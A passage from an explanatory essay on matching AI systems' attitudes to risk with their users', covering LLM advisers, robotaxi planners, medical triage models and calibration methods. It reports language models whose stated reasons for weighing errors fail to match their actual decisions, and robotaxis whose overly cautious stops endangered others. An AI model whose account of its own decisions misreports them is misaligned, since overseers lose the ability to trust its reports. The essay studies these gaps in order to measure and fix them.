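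A portfolio can also stop matching a client who hasn't changed. Choukhmane and colleagues found that the model mostly let portfolios drift with the market. If share prices double and bond prices stay the same, a client who starts with 60% in shares and 40% in bonds will end up with 75% in shares, a level of risk that neither she nor her adviser chose.

Users may not notice poor advice. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), a laboratory study of 64 people, found that language models often matched human advisers at finding out what clients wanted, but struggled when a client's needs conflicted. Misunderstanding those needs could lead to unsuitable investments. Participants were more satisfied with an extroverted AI adviser even though it gave worse advice, so a system that learns from clients' ratings could learn to advise them badly.

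### Human advisers also bring their own attitudes

*Retail Financial Advice: Does One Size Fit All?* (Foerster, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2017) found that among Canadian households, the choice of adviser explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the clients' own characteristics, including risk tolerance, age and time horizon. An adviser's own portfolio strongly predicted his clients' portfolios. A client could therefore end up with a portfolio that reflects her adviser's attitude to risk instead of her own.

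*One Advisor for the Whole World?* posed the same portfolio problem to leading language models in the languages of 21 countries. Their advice varied by model but hardly at all by the household's country, and the models failed to account for the household's existing assets and debts even when the prompt stated them.

Even so, the models seem to follow a client's stated risk tolerance more closely than the Canadian advisers did. The comparison is rough, because the models answered hypothetical questions, while the Canadian data describe real portfolios, which clients and past events also shape. A client can also check a model's advice by asking another model, which is easier than consulting a second human adviser.

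### How a self-driving car weighs time against risk

The planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed. A typical planner considers several manoeuvres, predicts what other road users will do, and scores each manoeuvre for delay, discomfort, rule-breaking and danger. Leaving out comfort and rules, its score might be

cost = seconds of delay + K × probability of a collision,

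where K is the number of seconds of delay that the planner treats as equal to one collision. It does the same job as the collision penalty in the earlier example of a car that earns a reward for each minute it saves. If a neural network does the planning, an observer may have to infer K from how the car drives.

In January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. In a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, *Recent accident just shows that Waymo vehicles drive too aggressively*, the retired accident investigator Debes (2026) gives the car's speed as 17 mph before braking and 6 mph on impact. He calculates that at 16 mph it would probably have stopped in time. This is plausible because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The braking that slowed the car from 17 to 6 mph would have slowed it from 16 to below 2 mph, and the car would also have travelled less far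 before the brakes took effect. Waymo had defended the car by saying that a human driver would probably have hit the child at about 14 mph. Debes replies that neither a human nor a robot should have been driving at 17 mph there.

Debes recommends passing stopped cars at 10 mph and concludes that Waymo programs its cars to drive too aggressively. Slowing from 17 to 10 mph for 50 metres adds about 4.6 seconds to a trip. If slowing down removes a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a child, a planner should do it when K, the delay it treats as being as bad as hitting a child, is above 4.6 million seconds, or about 53 days. If the planner puts the chance at one in 100 million, it should slow down only when K is above about 15 years. A car that keeps going at 17 mph may therefore give too little weight to a collision or underestimate the chance that a child is hidden from view, and its speed alone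 isn't enough to tell which.

### Tesla's speed profiles

Tesla lets drivers choose how boldly its driver-assistance system drives. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its American owner's manual, lists five profiles:

| Profile | What the manual describes |
|---|---|
| Sloth (the default) | drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | uses slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | drives at normal speed and follows the flow of traffic |
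| Hurry | drives faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | drives faster than Hurry, with still more lane changes |

According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, more assertive profiles also have a higher maximum speed. These documents describe speed and lane changes, but not how much collision risk each profile allows. Higher speeds generally make crashes worse, so the more assertive profiles probably allow more risk, but the size of the difference isn't public.

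The available profiles also vary by country. The version released in Australia in June 2026 had Sloth, Chill, Standard and Hurry but not Mad Max, according to the news site The Driven. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter for the Netherlands lists no profiles. Drivers there can set a maximum speed and a percentage by which the car may exceed the detected speed limit.

In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Tesla for information about Mad Max after drivers posted that it could exceed speed limits. The agency stressed that the human driver is fully responsible, according to Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025). Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025) reports that NHTSA had already opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the driver assistance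 system that includes Mad Max, based on 58 reports that included 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Those figures cover the whole system, so they don't show whether bolder profiles cause more crashes.

An earlier recall provides the clearest documented link between a setting and a risky manoeuvre. Tesla had offered a feature that let cars roll through all-way stop junctions without stopping completely. Drivers switched it on by choosing a mode called "Assertive", according to Insurance Journal (2022). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* lists further conditions, including a speed below 5.6 mph, good visibility and no relevant cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. The feature appeared to break state laws, and Tesla recalled it after questions from NHTSA, although the company knew of no crashes or injuries.

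Other cases of speeding are harder to interpret, because the car may give too little weight to the limit or may fail to read it. A Belgian road-safety group tested Tesla's Full Self-Driving around Brussels and found that it exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones and tried to pass cyclists illegally (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes*). *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS, reports that tests in Belgium and Denmark suggest the system has difficulty with speed limits and road signs. It also reports that Tesla has promised to stay within 10% of the limit, ahead of a possible EU vote on wider approval in December 2026. A car travelling 10% over the limit, at 33 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, still needs 21% more distance to brake than one travelling at the limit.

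In October 2026 NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) puts the fleet at about 1,000 vehicles and lists no crashes. The agency had three links to videos and had not decided whether to grant the petition.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo decides how its robotaxis drive, and it has made them bolder. Chris Ludwick, a senior product director, told the *Wall Street Journal* in late 2025 that the company wanted them to be "confidently assertive" because their earlier caution had caused disruption. For example, they now cross a double yellow line to get around a delivery truck blocking the lane. Wilkins, in *Waymo Has Been Reprogramming Its Robotaxis to Drive More Aggressively*, also describes illegal U-turns and a car that passed a red light and entered a police standoff, and blames the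 new programming. Ludwick's statement confirms the change in driving style, but the link to those incidents is an inference, since a software error in interpreting the scene could also have caused them.

Excessive caution can also be dangerous. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious. In one case, a car that wasn't approved for freeways took a wrong turn onto one and stopped in a traffic lane. A driver who swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Stopping put other people at risk, though it may have seemed the safe choice for the robotaxi.

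Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities through the end of 2025. That suggests the cars drive safely overall, but doesn't isolate the effect of the more assertive style.

More recent problems involved unusual instructions. On 6 November 2026, a Waymo tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic on a Californian freeway so that officers could clear debris (Police1, *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*). According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company suspended freeway driving nationwide. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* reports 11 incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none of which caused a collision, and two recalls that each appear to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

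One recall followed a crash in May. An officer had waved a robotaxi to a stop, but passing traffic then hid him from view, and the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Making the car more averse to collisions might not have prevented this, because the junction looked clear. The car needed to retain the officer's instruction to wait. The attempt to pass the police cars looks more like impatient driving, but no published document connects it to the "confidently assertive" programming, and the car may not have recognised the roadblock.

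### Who bears the risk

An investor who takes too much risk mostly harms herself and her family, so a system investing for her can sensibly aim to match her attitude to risk, as long as she can afford the losses. A driver gets the benefit of a faster journey but bears only part of the danger. Suppose a bolder driving profile saves her three minutes, which she values at 60p, and adds a one-in-a-million chance of a serious crash that would do £500,000 worth of harm to her and the same to other people. The extra risk costs her 50p on average, so she gains 10p. It also costs other people 50p, so the overall result is a loss of 40p. A car that perfectly matched her attitude to her own risk would wrongly choose the bolder profile.

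The rules in the two fields reflect this difference. Suitability rules require an adviser to find out what the client wants and can afford. Traffic laws set the same limits for bold and cautious drivers, and Tesla had to withdraw its rolling stops even though drivers had chosen them. A system can reasonably follow a driver's preference between lawful styles that are about equally safe for others, such as keeping to a slow lane or changing lanes a little more often, but that preference can't justify speeding past a school. Paté-Cornell imagines autonomous cars with a dial for the passenger's risk aversion, which could raise questions of liability if a car crashed while the dial was set to a high tolerance for risk.

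## How can a mismatch be detected?

A setting that adjusts a system's risk aversion is useful only to someone who knows how the system's attitude to risk differs from their own. This difference is hard to detect because a single choice can have several explanations. Suppose a screening system doesn't flag a patient whose risk of disease is 15%. It may have estimated the risk at 5%, or it may have estimated the risk correctly but flag only patients whose risk is above 20%. Its answers may also be erratic, so that it would flag the same patient on another try.

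A system that consistently underestimates risks can make the same choices as an accurate system that accepts higher risks, so observing more choices doesn't distinguish between them. A tester therefore needs the system's probability estimates as well as its decisions.

### Inferring a language model's error costs

Yamin and colleagues, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, collect both. They describe a patient to a language model and ask for the probability that the patient has a certain condition. In a separate session, they give the same description and ask for a decision. The model can diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer, which means leaving the decision until after further tests. If p is the model's probability, the expected costs are:

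- (1 − p) × C_FP for diagnosing the condition
- p × C_FN for ruling it out
- C_D for deferring

If a false alarm carries a loss of 1, a miss 4 and a deferral 0.3, the choice with the lowest expected loss is to rule the condition out when its probability is below 0.075, diagnose it above 0.70 and defer in between.

Real choices are less regular, so the researchers assume that a model usually picks the action with the lowest expected loss but sometimes picks another. The odds of one action over another are e raised to the power of the second action's expected loss minus the first's. The researchers then search for the three losses that make the recorded decisions most probable. The ratios between these losses describe the model's priorities, and their overall size shows how consistently the model acts on them. For example, at a probability of 0.30, losses of 2 for a false alarm and 8 for a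 miss give odds of only 2.7 to 1 in favor of diagnosing over ruling out, but losses of 20 and 80 give odds of about 22,000 to 1. Buchanan and Foster could skip the question about probabilities in their portfolio tests because their prompts stated every return and risk.

The four tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants. The researchers tested GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek R1. They also asked each model to state the costs, in general and for particular patients. The table shows how often each set of costs, combined with the model's probabilities, implied the decision the model made.

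| Model | Costs the model stated in general | Costs it stated for each patient | Costs inferred from its choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% |

The costs that GPT-5 stated with minimal reasoning predicted its decisions less accurately than picking one of the three actions at random, which would match a third of them. The comparison favours the inferred costs, because the researchers fitted them to the same decisions. The prompt also asked what the costs "should be", and a model might answer that sensibly without describing its own decisions. Either way, a hospital shouldn't rely on a model's own account of how it weighs errors.

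The high matches also need careful interpretation. In some tasks, the models deferred for almost every patient. Such a model's decisions are easy to match by setting the penalty for deferral near zero, but the match reveals very little about how the model weighs a miss against a false alarm. To learn this, a tester should also record what the model decides when it can't defer.

The same approach can recover a curved utility function. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) uses models' stated chances of succeeding at tasks and their decisions about which contracts to accept to infer how much the models value different levels of profit. The decisions were roughly rational given those stated chances.

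### Can an instruction change the costs?

Yamin and colleagues then tested whether a user can set a model's priorities by stating them. They added the costs of a miss, a false alarm and a deferral to the prompt, then re-estimated the costs implied by the model's new decisions. They measured progress in doublings, so if a model's ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost was 2 and the instruction implied 8, a new ratio of 4 was halfway. They counted a result as on target if it covered 80% to 120% of the distance, which in this example means a ratio between about 6.1 and 10.6.

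The ratios usually moved in the right direction, but many fell short of the target and others overshot it. GPT-5 was the most likely to reach the target with high reasoning effort and the most likely to fall short with minimal effort. Llama was the most likely to overshoot. Some ratios moved away from the target, so a model told to give more weight to missed disease may give it less. This happened in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, 25% with minimal effort and a larger share for DeepSeek R1. It was more common for the ratio of misses to false alarms than for the cost of deferral.

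If a model's ratio was already 7.5 and the target was 8, a slip to 7.4 counts as a move in the wrong direction but would hardly change any decision. The reduction in the user's losses is therefore a more informative measure of an instruction's effect. The researchers predicted this reduction for each instruction by assuming that the model would adopt the stated costs exactly. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56. It rose to 0.91 when they instead used the costs fitted to the model's new decisions, which suggests that the models fell short mostly because they adopted the instructions only in part.

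When the researchers added the patient's true probability to the prompt, the models deferred less, as if deferring now carried a larger penalty. A hospital that feeds a risk score to a language model may therefore change the model's priorities as well as its information.

Newer models seem to follow such instructions better. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) expressed the same threshold in three ways. For a threshold of 10%, they told a model to act if the probability of the event was above 10%, that a miss was nine times as bad as a false alarm, or that acting was a bet that gained nine points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. The tasks were kidney-disease screening, the deduction game Werewolf and predicting the results of social science experiments. The thresholds they inferred for GPT-5.6 Terra were close to the instructed ones in all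 three wordings. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the wording, and were often higher for bets. The researchers note that this could be risk aversion, since a bet can prompt a dislike of variable outcomes that a comparison of errors does not. None of these decisions allowed the model to defer, so the results don't show whether newer models also handle deferral better.

### Are the stated probabilities the ones behind the decisions?

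These inferences depend on the probabilities the models report. If a model reports lower probabilities than it acts on, its threshold will look lower than it is. Random errors have less effect. When Yamin and colleagues added noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the typical inferred ratio changed by at most 2.5%.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that requires no assumption about the model's priorities. If the stated probability contains everything the model knows about a patient, the model's decision shouldn't help to predict who is ill among patients with the same stated probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a probability of 30% and diagnoses half of them. If 25 of those 50 are ill but only 5 of the other 50 are, its decisions use information that its probabilities leave out. The researchers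 found such gaps in medical tasks, but the gaps were small for the strongest models. A model that makes decisions at random would also pass this check, so the researchers also test whether a model acts more often as its stated probability rises.

Smolin and Wilder's results are encouraging too. They asked models for 16 judgements and decisions about each case and used the answers to estimate a single underlying belief. For the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. In a separate test of two less capable models, about half of the variation in the probabilities a model gave for the same case came from differences in the reasoning it had produced beforehand. It is therefore sensible to ask several times and average the answers.

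A tester should ask for the probability before mentioning any costs. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* reports that small models (2 to 12 billion parameters) change their stated probabilities once the prompt includes payoffs. Larger models can do the same. In the revealed-preference study, Llama's probabilities typically differed by 0.10 when the researchers repeated a question, and by 0.22 when they added costs to it. Suppose a model estimates a patient's risk at 15%, raises the estimate to 25% after reading that a miss is very costly, and then flags the patient. A tester who records only the 25% won't see that the costs changed the model's stated probability.

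Traditional software with a score and a fixed cut-off is easier to test. If 8% of the patients who score just above the cut-off turn out to have sepsis, the hospital acts once the probability of sepsis reaches about 8%, which means it treats a miss as about 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm. The test works even if the score isn't a probability.

### Working back from a forecaster's errors

When a system forecasts a number, its errors can indicate its attitude to risk. If an app's forecast of a train's delay is too high on 80 days out of 100, the app behaves as if its developer had chosen pinball loss with α = 0.8, which makes each minute of underestimate four times as bad as a minute of overestimate. With only 100 days of data, the true share of forecasts that are too high could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 7.3.

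Elliott, Timmermann and Komunjer (2005) develop a general version of this method in *Estimation and Testing of Forecast Rationality under Flexible Loss*. They assume a family of loss functions and estimate which one would make the observed forecasts rational, without seeing the forecasting model. Economists had often concluded from biased forecasts that the forecasters were irrational. In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2005), the same three economists show that the usual tests can hardly distinguish an irrational forecaster from one who minds errors in one direction slightly more than errors in the other.

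A tester can look for irrationality by splitting the forecasts according to something the forecaster knew. If the app's forecast is too high on 80% of wet days and 80% of dry days, a single α could explain its errors. If it is too high on 95% of dry days and 65% of wet ones, the app is probably making poor use of weather information. But this check could miss the mistakes of an app that learned from one exceptionally bad winter. Such an app might overestimate delays equally often in all weathers, and a tester could mistake the effect of its outdated data for caution.

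### Measuring the user's attitude

People's attitudes to risk are no easier to measure. Researchers ask people to choose between lotteries, ask them how willing they are to take risks, or find out how often they do risky things. A well-known lottery test by Holt and Laury has ten pairs of options. In each pair, the safer option pays $2.00 or $1.60, and the riskier one pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of getting the larger sum is 10% in the first pair and rises to 100% in the last. A risk-neutral person takes the safer option four times and then switches, while a risk-averse person switches later.

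*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* of these methods (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. It estimated the reliability of each type of measure, which is the share of the differences between people's scores that isn't random error.

| Type of measure | Example | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated attitude | "Are you generally willing to take risks?" | 0.61 |
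| Reported behaviour | number of days with an alcoholic drink last week | 0.60 |
| Lotteries and similar tasks | share of risky options chosen | 0.25 |

About three-quarters of the differences in people's lottery scores are noise. Adding more lotteries may not reduce it much, because the number of questions in a measure explained almost none of the variation in how stable the scores were. The stability of reported behaviour varies greatly by topic, from 0.91 for smoking to 0.18 for ethical risks.

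The measures also agree poorly with one another, with mostly small correlations between them. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* of such measures gives 0.5 as the minimum correlation for two measures meant to capture the same thing. Noise explains part of the shortfall, because a lottery task with a reliability of 0.25 and a self-rating with a reliability of 0.61 could correlate at no more than about 0.39 even if they measured the same trait. But Bagaïni and colleagues doubt that the measures capture a single trait.

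In the third paper of *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck and colleagues discuss what data an AI agent should use to learn people's attitudes to risk. They trust real behaviour more than hypothetical choices, and general self-ratings more than lotteries. Holt and Laury found that people were more cautious when playing for real money, and that higher stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. The same person can also look cautious in one type of lottery task and bold in another. By contrast, in a survey of about 22,000 Germans, a simple question about willingness to take risks predicted choices in an experiment with real payoffs.

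Real behaviour can also be hard to interpret. Someone who owns no shares may dislike risk or may have no savings. A trading app records what an investor bought but not which alternatives she considered, so a system could infer a preference from a comparison she never made. Attitudes also differ between areas of life. In the German survey, people's answers about driving, health, money and other subjects correlated at about 0.5. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a person's general self-rating, adjusting it for one area based on what the person does there, and not applying that adjustment to other areas.

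A self-rating of 7 out of 10 still can't be compared with a system's threshold of 20%, so the tester has to ask about the decision itself. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do no more than 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means her threshold is 10%. Such answers can be unstable too, and a range from 5% to 15% may represent them better than a single number.

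### For which users does a system help?

A range is enough for the next step, which is to check whether the system's advice is good for people with those thresholds. Vickers and Elkin introduced a method for this in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). For a user with threshold t, the net benefit of a system tested on n people is

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

where TP is the number of true positives, the people with the disease whom the system flags, and FP is the number of false positives. The last term converts false alarms into the same unit as cancers found. At a threshold of 10% it is 1/9, so nine unnecessary biopsies cancel out one cancer found.

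Vickers and colleagues describe an imaginary test for men with a raised level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of every 1,000 men, 100 have a dangerous cancer. The test finds 40 of these and raises 90 false alarms. Suppose it also has a more sensitive setting, which finds 80 cancers and raises 360 false alarms. The table shows the net benefit per 1,000 men.

| User's threshold | Biopsy for everyone | Sensitive setting | Strict setting | Biopsy for nobody |
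|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82 | 73 | 38 | 0 |
| 5% | 53 | 61 | 35 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | −125 | −10 | 18 | 0 |
| 40% | −500 | −160 | −20 | 0 |

The sensitive setting is best for men with thresholds between about 4% and 13%, and the strict setting is best for those between about 13% and 31%. Men with lower thresholds do best if everyone has a biopsy, and those with higher thresholds do best if no one does. For a man with a threshold of 10%, a clinic that uses the strict setting loses the equivalent of finding 10 cancers per 1,000 men. For a man with a threshold of 20%, the sensitive setting is worse than no biopsies at all.

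A decision curve plots these figures across all reasonable thresholds. Someone has to decide which thresholds are reasonable, and Vickers and colleagues stop at 20% because they think nobody should require a risk above that before a prostate biopsy. Their curves are for evaluating a system across many patients, not for advising an individual.

A low net benefit may come from inaccurate probabilities rather than the wrong priorities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a model's predictions by ten. The model would still rank patients equally well, but a man with a 40% risk would be told it was 4% and would probably decline a biopsy. A tester should therefore correct the probabilities against known outcomes and recalculate the net benefit. If the system's advice still has a lower net benefit than the corrected probabilities give at the user's own threshold, the remaining gap comes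 from the threshold.

### What a log of overrides can add

Once a system is in use, a hospital can record when doctors go against its advice. These decisions have real consequences, so they are better evidence than answers to hypothetical questions. If the system advises against testing patients it scores between 10% and 20%, and doctors often order the tests anyway, their threshold may be lower than the system's.

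People who override the system may also have information that it lacks. The check that Yamin, Tang and colleagues designed for language models can help show whether they do. Suppose the system estimates a 15% chance of illness for each of 200 patients and recommends no test because its threshold is 20%. The doctors override it for 40 of these patients, and 30 of the 200 turn out to be ill.

| | Ill among the 40 overrides | Ill among the other 160 |
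|---|---|---|
| Doctors have no extra information | 6 (15%) | 24 (15%) |
| Doctors have extra information | 16 (40%) | 14 (9%) |

In the second row, the doctors could share the system's threshold of 20% and still be right to override it. In the first row, they seem to be testing patients at a risk of 15%, which suggests a lower threshold. But they might have wrongly believed those 40 patients were at higher risk, or chosen them more or less at random.

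The hospital also needs to know which untested patients were ill, and it may never find out. A lack of overrides does not prove that doctors agree with the advice. As McLaughlin and Spiess argue, a doctor may follow advice she disagrees with because she would face worse consequences for an error made against it than for one made by following it. Other doctors may be too busy to question the advice. The hospital can therefore use an override log to decide where to look for a mismatch, but it still has to ask doctors and patients what they want.

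### A test that a hospital or firm could run

Together, the methods form a procedure, illustrated here with a hospital whose software recommends scans. A bank could use the same procedure for blocked payments.

1. **Collect past cases with known outcomes.** Include many with risks near the thresholds that doctors and patients might choose. Cases at 1% or 90% reveal little, because almost any threshold treats them alike.
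2. **Get the system's probabilities.** For a language model, ask in a fresh session without mentioning costs, repeat the question several times and average the answers. Compare the results with what happened to the patients.
3. **Record its recommendations separately.** Use the same prompt and settings as in daily work, and fit the threshold that best explains the recommendations. If no threshold explains most of them, the system has no stable attitude to compare with anyone's.
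4. **Ask doctors and patients for their thresholds.** Ask how many scans they would accept to find one case, and put the question again a few weeks later in different words. Keep the range of answers as well as the average.
5. **Calculate the net benefit across that range.** Compare the system's advice with scanning everyone, scanning nobody, and applying each person's own threshold to the corrected probabilities.
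6. **Test whether instructions work.** State the same threshold as a probability, as a ratio of costs and as a bet, as Smolin and Wilder did, and check that the recommendations move the right way by about the right amount.
7. **Keep a log after launch.** Record the probability, the recommendation, the doctor's decision and reason, and the outcome. Follow up a random sample of patients who had no scan, so that missed cases come to light.

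Suppose the test finds that the software's probabilities are accurate and its threshold is 20%, while most patients' thresholds are between 5% and 10%. The hospital has good evidence of a mismatch, which affects patients whose risk is between their own threshold and 20%. If the software instead estimates a 15% risk as 5%, changing its threshold would only hide the error in its estimates. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the model, the prompt or the equipment changes, since any of these can alter the system's advice, as the upgrade to the British mammography machines did.

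## How can a mismatch be reduced?

A developer can adjust a system to how bad its user considers each kind of error, either during training or afterwards. If a hospital considers a missed pneumonia 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer can make training penalise it 99 times as heavily, or leave that weighting out of training and apply it later. In experiments on chest X-rays and photographs, Autor and colleagues found that models usually did better when the weighting was applied after training.

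### Training on the user's costs

Autor and colleagues explain the result by separating two tasks. A classifier has to learn to estimate from the X-ray how likely each disease is, and then choose what to report given that probability. Weights make the model choose as the hospital would want, but they can weaken the training signal for the first task. Training changes a model to lower its loss, so the model learns little from a distinction that hardly affects the loss.

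With a weight of 99, true probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% become scores of about 92%, 99% and 99.9%, so telling these patients apart does little to reduce the training loss. Learning to do so could still help a doctor who weighs errors the same way, even though she would treat all three. The X-ray features that separate a 10% risk from a 50% risk may also help to separate 0.5% from 2%, and those two patients are on opposite sides of her 1% threshold for treatment.

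The researchers used 91,324 X-rays, each labelled with one condition or none. In one version, they applied the weight of 99 during training. In the other, they trained without weights and then used the same weight to adjust the probabilities. The table shows averages over five runs. Lower loss and higher classification scores are better. Correctly identifying the condition in question counts 99 times as much towards the classification score.

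| Condition given extra weight | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights applied afterwards | Score, weights in training | Score, weights applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |

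Loss improved consistently, and for every condition except infiltration, the worst run with later adjustment had a lower loss than the best run with weighted training. The classification score rose by about 6% for pneumonia and 2% for pneumothorax, but not for the other two conditions. Smaller gains in classification are to be expected, because a better probability changes a decision only if it falls on the other side of the threshold.

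A developer who removes the weights without adjusting the cut-off will make the mismatch worse. For pneumonia, unweighted training without this adjustment did worse than weighted training on both measures.

The result has limits. These models chose among many conditions at once. An earlier study by three of the same authors treated pneumonia as a yes-or-no question and found an effect that was statistically significant but economically small. The theory doesn't guarantee the result either. Weighting moves high probabilities closer together but very low ones further apart, so 0.1% and 1% become 9% and 50%. Autor and colleagues accept that weighted training could therefore work better in some settings. They also leave out sequences of decisions, such as driving, and situations unlike those in the system's training.

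For a yes-or-no decision, the evidence that weighting some errors more heavily in training harms learning is a fairly weak reason to avoid such weights. A stronger reason is that a model trained without them can serve users however serious they consider each kind of error.

### Passing on the probability

Suppose a patient first considers a missed cancer nine times as bad as a false alarm, and after a relative's illness considers it 19 times as bad. If the system reports a calibrated probability, her threshold for acting falls from 10% to 5% without any retraining. If the developer trained the system using the original 9-to-1 ratio, it needs a new model or a correction to its scores.

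The correction is simple when the weight is known. For a yes-or-no classifier trained with a weight w on positive cases, a score s corresponds to a probability of

q = (s/w) / (s/w + 1 − s).

A formula can remove the effect of the weight, turning the 84% score from the earlier pneumonia example back into a probability of about 5%. A hospital can use it only if the vendor discloses the weight. Otherwise, the hospital has to fit its own conversion by comparing past scores with outcomes. In either case, it should check the converted scores against outcomes, since a formula doesn't correct other errors in the model.

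Reporting a probability leaves the user to decide how she weighs the errors and turn that into a threshold, which the students who set their own detector thresholds did poorly. Software can do the conversion for her. For example, she could enter how many biopsies she would accept to find one cancer, and the software would apply the matching threshold. She would still have to choose that number, but she wouldn't have to judge what a 7% risk means for her.

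People need time to weigh a risk themselves. A patient can think about a biopsy for a week, but a passenger can't approve each lane change, and a nurse with dozens of alerts can't weigh each one individually. In those settings, someone has to choose the threshold for acting in advance, even if the system estimates the probabilities well.

A single probability also isn't enough for some decisions. An investor who hears that a fund has a 60% chance of beating her savings account can't tell how much to put into it, because she doesn't know how large the gains and losses might be. She needs the fund's average return and the spread of its returns, or a portfolio based on those figures and her risk aversion.

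### Prompts and examples

The easiest way to reduce a mismatch with a language model is to describe the desired attitude to risk in the prompt. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, Wang, Li and Chen (2025) tried this on six small open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The models answered a 13-question test that financial planners use. One question offers a choice between $1,000 in cash and gambles such as a 5% chance of $100,000. A higher total score means a greater willingness to take risks.

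With a neutral prompt, all six models scored between 23 and 28, which counts as average on the test. A bold prompt raised every model's score, and a cautious prompt lowered it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 22.7 to 44.6 with a bold prompt and to 15.9 with a cautious one. Scores changed most for models trained to follow instructions. A version of Qwen trained for mathematics changed much less, scoring 33.3 with the bold prompt and 25.0 with the cautious one.

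This shows only that a prompt can shift a model's attitude to risk in a chosen direction. Someone with a threshold of 10% also needs to control the size of the shift. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the models up to 40 examples of choices between lotteries, all made by a chooser with a known utility function, and asked them to choose between new lotteries as that chooser would. More examples didn't make the models' choices more accurate.

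Newer models may do better. Ellis and Huang's agent benefited from seeing a person's earlier choices, and GPT-5.6 Terra largely followed the thresholds that Smolin and Wilder gave it. But some models barely respond to instructions about risk, like the fully tuned Mistral that Ouyang and colleagues told to be risk-loving. A deployer therefore has to test the instruction on the model it will use.

### Further training

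Wang and colleagues had more success with further training. They generated choices from six target utility functions and trained the models on those choices in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to produce the target's choice. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) teaches it to make that choice more likely relative to the rejected one. The table gives the share of new choices that each of two models got right. The last column shows how often the target's own utility function predicts its choices, which is below 100% because those choices are partly random.

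| Target chooser | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, fine-tuning | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, DPO | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-7B Instruct, DPO | Target's own function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately risk averse (logarithmic utility) | 83.4% | 92.2% | 86.0% | 88.6% | 94.3% |
| Risk seeking | 92.3% | 98.3% | 94.1% | 97.8% | 99.9% |
| Strongly risk averse | 68.0% | 90.9% | 93.0% | 87.2% | 98.6% |
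| Loss averse (losses count 2.25 times) | 85.2% | 92.6% | 87.1% | 88.9% | 94.7% |

DPO did better in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and target. But a high score doesn't prove that a model has learned the target's utility curve. A model could match many choices of a strongly risk-averse target just by picking the option whose worst outcome is better.

The training carried over only partly to other tasks. When choosing among four lotteries, the DPO models matched the target's choice in 71% to 94% of cases, compared with 25% for guessing. On a questionnaire about money, health, ethics, recreation and social life, the training changed their answers about money most. Buchanan and Foster tested their retrained copies of Llama only on portfolios in a familiar format. A model trained on lotteries may therefore not show the same caution in hospital triage.

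As a side effect, the model trained to seek risk most strongly also rated risky situations as less dangerous than the other models did, so the training may have changed its beliefs as well as its preferences. A risk-seeking adviser can suit a risk-seeking client, but not if it underestimates danger and so misleads her about the risks she is accepting.

### Adapting to a described person

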